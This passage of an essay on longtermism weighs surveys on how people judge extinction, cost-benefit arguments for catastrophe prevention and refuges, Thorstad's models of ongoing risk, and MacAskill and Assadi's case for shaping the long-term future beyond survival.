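Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on 1,251 British adults. They changed the share of people killed in the lesser catastrophe from 99% to 80%, to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between nobody and 80% dying. The researchers describe this view as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

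Some other participants read a version of the question with a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. Others read that, unless everyone died, people would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. The researchers then repeated the survey with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
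|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The victims become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The future will be long and wonderful | 77% | 67% |

The zebra version suggests that people usually focus on the human victims, and the reminder suggests that many don't think about the long term unless someone mentions it. But the reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The 77% shows what people think if a wonderful future is guaranteed, which nobody can promise. Schubert (2019), in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes that people's views may be unstable, partly because most haven't thought much about the subject.

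### Two sets of priorities

People who leave out future generations would still pay to prevent catastrophes, but they would rank preventive measures differently. The table shows the value of lowering the chance of each of four events by one percentage point. It uses Ord's estimates that this century has a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by such a war.

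| Event made one point less likely | Living people saved, in expectation | Fall in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that kills everyone | 80 million | 1 point |
| A nuclear war that kills 5 billion | 50 million | 0.02 points |
| A pandemic that kills 80 million | 0.8 million | Almost none |
| Survivors of a catastrophe never rebuild civilisation | Few or none | 1 point |

Preventing the nuclear war is worth five-eighths as much as preventing the deadliest pandemic to someone who counts only the living, but a fiftieth as much to someone who cares only about existential risk. Shulman and Thornley note that the second figure understates the longtermist's reasons to prevent nuclear war, because a war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other disasters, or leave worse societies in charge of its future.

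Smaller pandemics also matter more if only people alive today count. On that view, a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people is exactly as bad as a 0.1% chance of one that kills everybody. A longtermist would much rather remove the second risk.

Leaving out future generations also favours action against dangers that could strike soon, but this rules out few dangers. Baum surveyed threats ranging from climate change to physics experiments and found that nearly all of them could strike in the near future. The exceptions include the gradual warming of the sun and hostile replies to messages we send to very distant aliens.

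Baum adds that many protective measures have other benefits, which he calls co-benefits. Better public health systems contain ordinary outbreaks, energy-efficient buildings save their owners money, and peace helps the economy grow. Governments can also build protection into existing work, as towns do when they include flood protection in ordinary planning. He concludes that such motives could support action against most, and probably a large majority, of the total risk. This is an informed guess, because he lists examples for each threat without measuring how much risk they would remove.

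He also lists measures that perhaps only concern for the far future could justify. Countries could give up promising technologies altogether, permanently blockade islands such as Japan and Great Britain to keep out disease, or drill around supervolcanoes to draw off their heat. Each would be very expensive or deprive living people of a great deal, while only slightly reducing their risk of death.

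### Who would pay for a refuge?

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge whose occupants could rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe.

Suppose that refuges for 10,000 people cost $16.5 billion over ten years and have a one in a thousand chance of saving their occupants when everyone else dies. They save ten living people in expectation, at $1.65 billion each, which is more than any government would pay to save a life through road safety. If the survivors would have 100 trillion descendants, counting those descendants lowers the cost per life to less than 20 cents.

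A government that counts only its living citizens might still build refuges, because some citizens care about the future and would pay to protect it. The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that cost-benefit analysis should include this altruistic willingness to pay, since people are worse off when others disregard their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it assessed rules on access to buildings. It considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do, and noted that even pennies per person would justify the cost.

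One objection is that people also care about the costs others bear. If an analysis includes my pleasure at your benefits but leaves out my regret at your taxes, it makes every project look too good. Shulman and Thornley reply that this problem doesn't arise with refuges, because future generations would benefit from them without paying.

If Americans were willing to pay an average of just $5 a year each for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough to build extensive refuges. It is about 4% of the yearly cost of their $400 billion package.

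Surveys suggest, but don't prove, that $5 is realistic. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of extinction. The median answer was 11%, and the median guess at current spending was 2%. For someone who earns $50,000, 11% is $5,500 a year, so $5 would be realistic even if people would pay only a thousandth of what their answers imply. But the question covered all measures against extinction, including those that protect the people answering, and people may say that the world should spend money without being willing to pay that share themselves.

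When another 251 Americans ranked eight public issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People in the first group typically put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to deserve the highest priority.

Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists can increase citizens' willingness to pay by making their case, as environmentalists did over about six decades. Coleman and colleagues' experiments suggest that changing people's beliefs about extinction may not change what they want to fund. In one, participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people. This roughly halved how likely they thought extinction would have to be before it became the top priority, but didn't change how they ranked it against other issues. In another, 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighing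 probabilities against stakes didn't change participants' priorities either. Neither experiment tested arguments about future generations, so longtermists could still do better.

### Would the future be almost as safe?

Shulman and Thornley claim that a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that followed strong longtermism. If they are right, leaving out future generations harms those generations very little.

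Their first reason is that the best measures are the same for both governments, since research on AI safety and early detection of new diseases protect the living as well as their descendants. Their second is that further spending brings steeply diminishing returns, because measures that fail the cost-benefit test are less effective to begin with, and the measures already in place leave less risk for them to reduce.

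Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of such an outbreak, and a network that detects new diseases would halve the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

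Their argument makes the claim plausible for spending on pandemics, but they don't estimate the size of the gap, and their graph comparing various measures is provisional and not to scale. Their best guess is that the $400 billion package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade from 1.85% to 1.35%, which leaves nearly three-quarters of it. Other measures might also pass the test, but nobody has shown that the remaining risk would be hard to reduce however much was spent. On the cautious inputs, the US government should pay at most $646 billion for each further cut of 0.1 percentage points. If cuts were available at $3 trillion each, ten of them would cost about a year of American output and remove most of the remaining risk, and a strong longtermist would want to buy them even though almost no voter would.

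Leaving out future generations could make the most difference to how long to delay AI, because living people lose possible cures while they wait. In Bostrom's timing model with the actual death rate, people facing a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait about 11 years, until it reaches 6%. If a longtermist government waited 20 years, the risk would fall to 2.4%. That further reduction of 3.6 points is about seven times Shulman and Thornley's best guess for the effect of the whole package.

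A small difference in risk can also matter enormously to a longtermist. In the pathogen example, a third measure that halved the remaining risk would remove only an eighth of a percentage point, but with 100 trillion future people at stake, that would save 125 billion lives in expectation. Reducing risk "almost as much" is therefore a good result for people alive today but may look like a terrible failure to a longtermist.

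Shulman and Thornley nevertheless want longtermists to commit themselves in politics to the cost-benefit policy, including altruistic willingness to pay. This means not lobbying for more, either in private or after the government has adopted the policy. One reason is respect for their fellow citizens' preferences. Another is that people who fear longtermists would impose heavy sacrifices may shut them out of politics, which would leave both the living and future generations less safe. Since longtermists would have a strong motive to break this commitment, Shulman and Thornley suggest writing the cost-benefit test into law.

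### How much is the future worth if the danger continues?

The 125 billion figure assumes that humanity will enjoy its long future once it survives the present danger. Thorstad questions this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

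v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't affect later risks. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Surviving is worth v / r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all the later ones. The action is therefore worth

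f × r × (v / r) = f × v

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and these two effects cancel out.

Longtermists can argue that reducing risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, wealth or settlements in space would end the danger quickly. A few colonists on Mars, for example, would be unlikely to stop a machine that had taken control of the Earth. But he doesn't address the possibility that advanced AI itself could make humanity safe, which many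 longtermists consider the most likely way for the danger to end.

This criticism barely affects the case based on living people, which never depended on later centuries. If the danger comes soon, halving a 20% risk saves an expected 800 million of the 8 billion people alive, and halving a 2% risk saves 80 million. A higher risk therefore strengthens the case for someone who counts only the living. They need to make one small correction, because people saved from one catastrophe might die in another, but at 20% per century they would lose only a few per cent of their remaining years. Thorstad accepts that his arguments have little force against measures cheap enough to be worthwhile for the living alone.

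In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to a published biosecurity estimate in which spending $250 billion removes 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats. The table sets that risk at 2% per century, the top of the published range, and adds the result for people alive now.

| Who counts | Cost per year of life saved |
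|---|---|
| Everyone for the next million years, with risk reduced in every century and no other dangers | $0.125 |
| The same people, with a total risk of 20% per century and biological risk reduced only in this one | $250 |
| Only people alive now, if the danger comes soon | About $5,000 |

Including future people makes the programme about 40,000 times as valuable in the original estimate, but 20 times as valuable after Thorstad's corrections. Malaria nets save a year of life for about $95, so on these figures a donor should choose the nets even if future people count as much as people alive today.

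### Goals other than survival

People who care about the future may also want to improve it in ways unrelated to survival. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that longtermists should not focus only on preventing existential catastrophe. They think "lock-in", in which some set of values, institutions or powers becomes practically permanent, is at least as likely this century as extinction. AI could make lock-in possible because AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely and copy themselves without changing their goals.

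MacAskill and Assadi therefore want longtermists to take on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include deciding what rights digital minds should have, who may settle other star systems, and who controls the first very capable AI. Some of this work would also benefit people alive now. They have strong reason to prevent a dictatorship that would begin in their lifetimes, but much less reason to care who owns distant stars. Shulman and Thornley compare the two policies only by how much they reduce existential risk, so this difference would remain even if their claim were correct.

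MacAskill and Assadi also describe a case in which safety and a good future conflict. In their example, terrorists will soon have weapons that can kill everyone, and a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. A longtermist should reject this government, because a certain loss of 5% is worse than a 1% chance of losing everything. People who count only the living should reject it too if it would make their own remaining years 5% worse. But they should accept it if its rule would become oppressive only after they had died.
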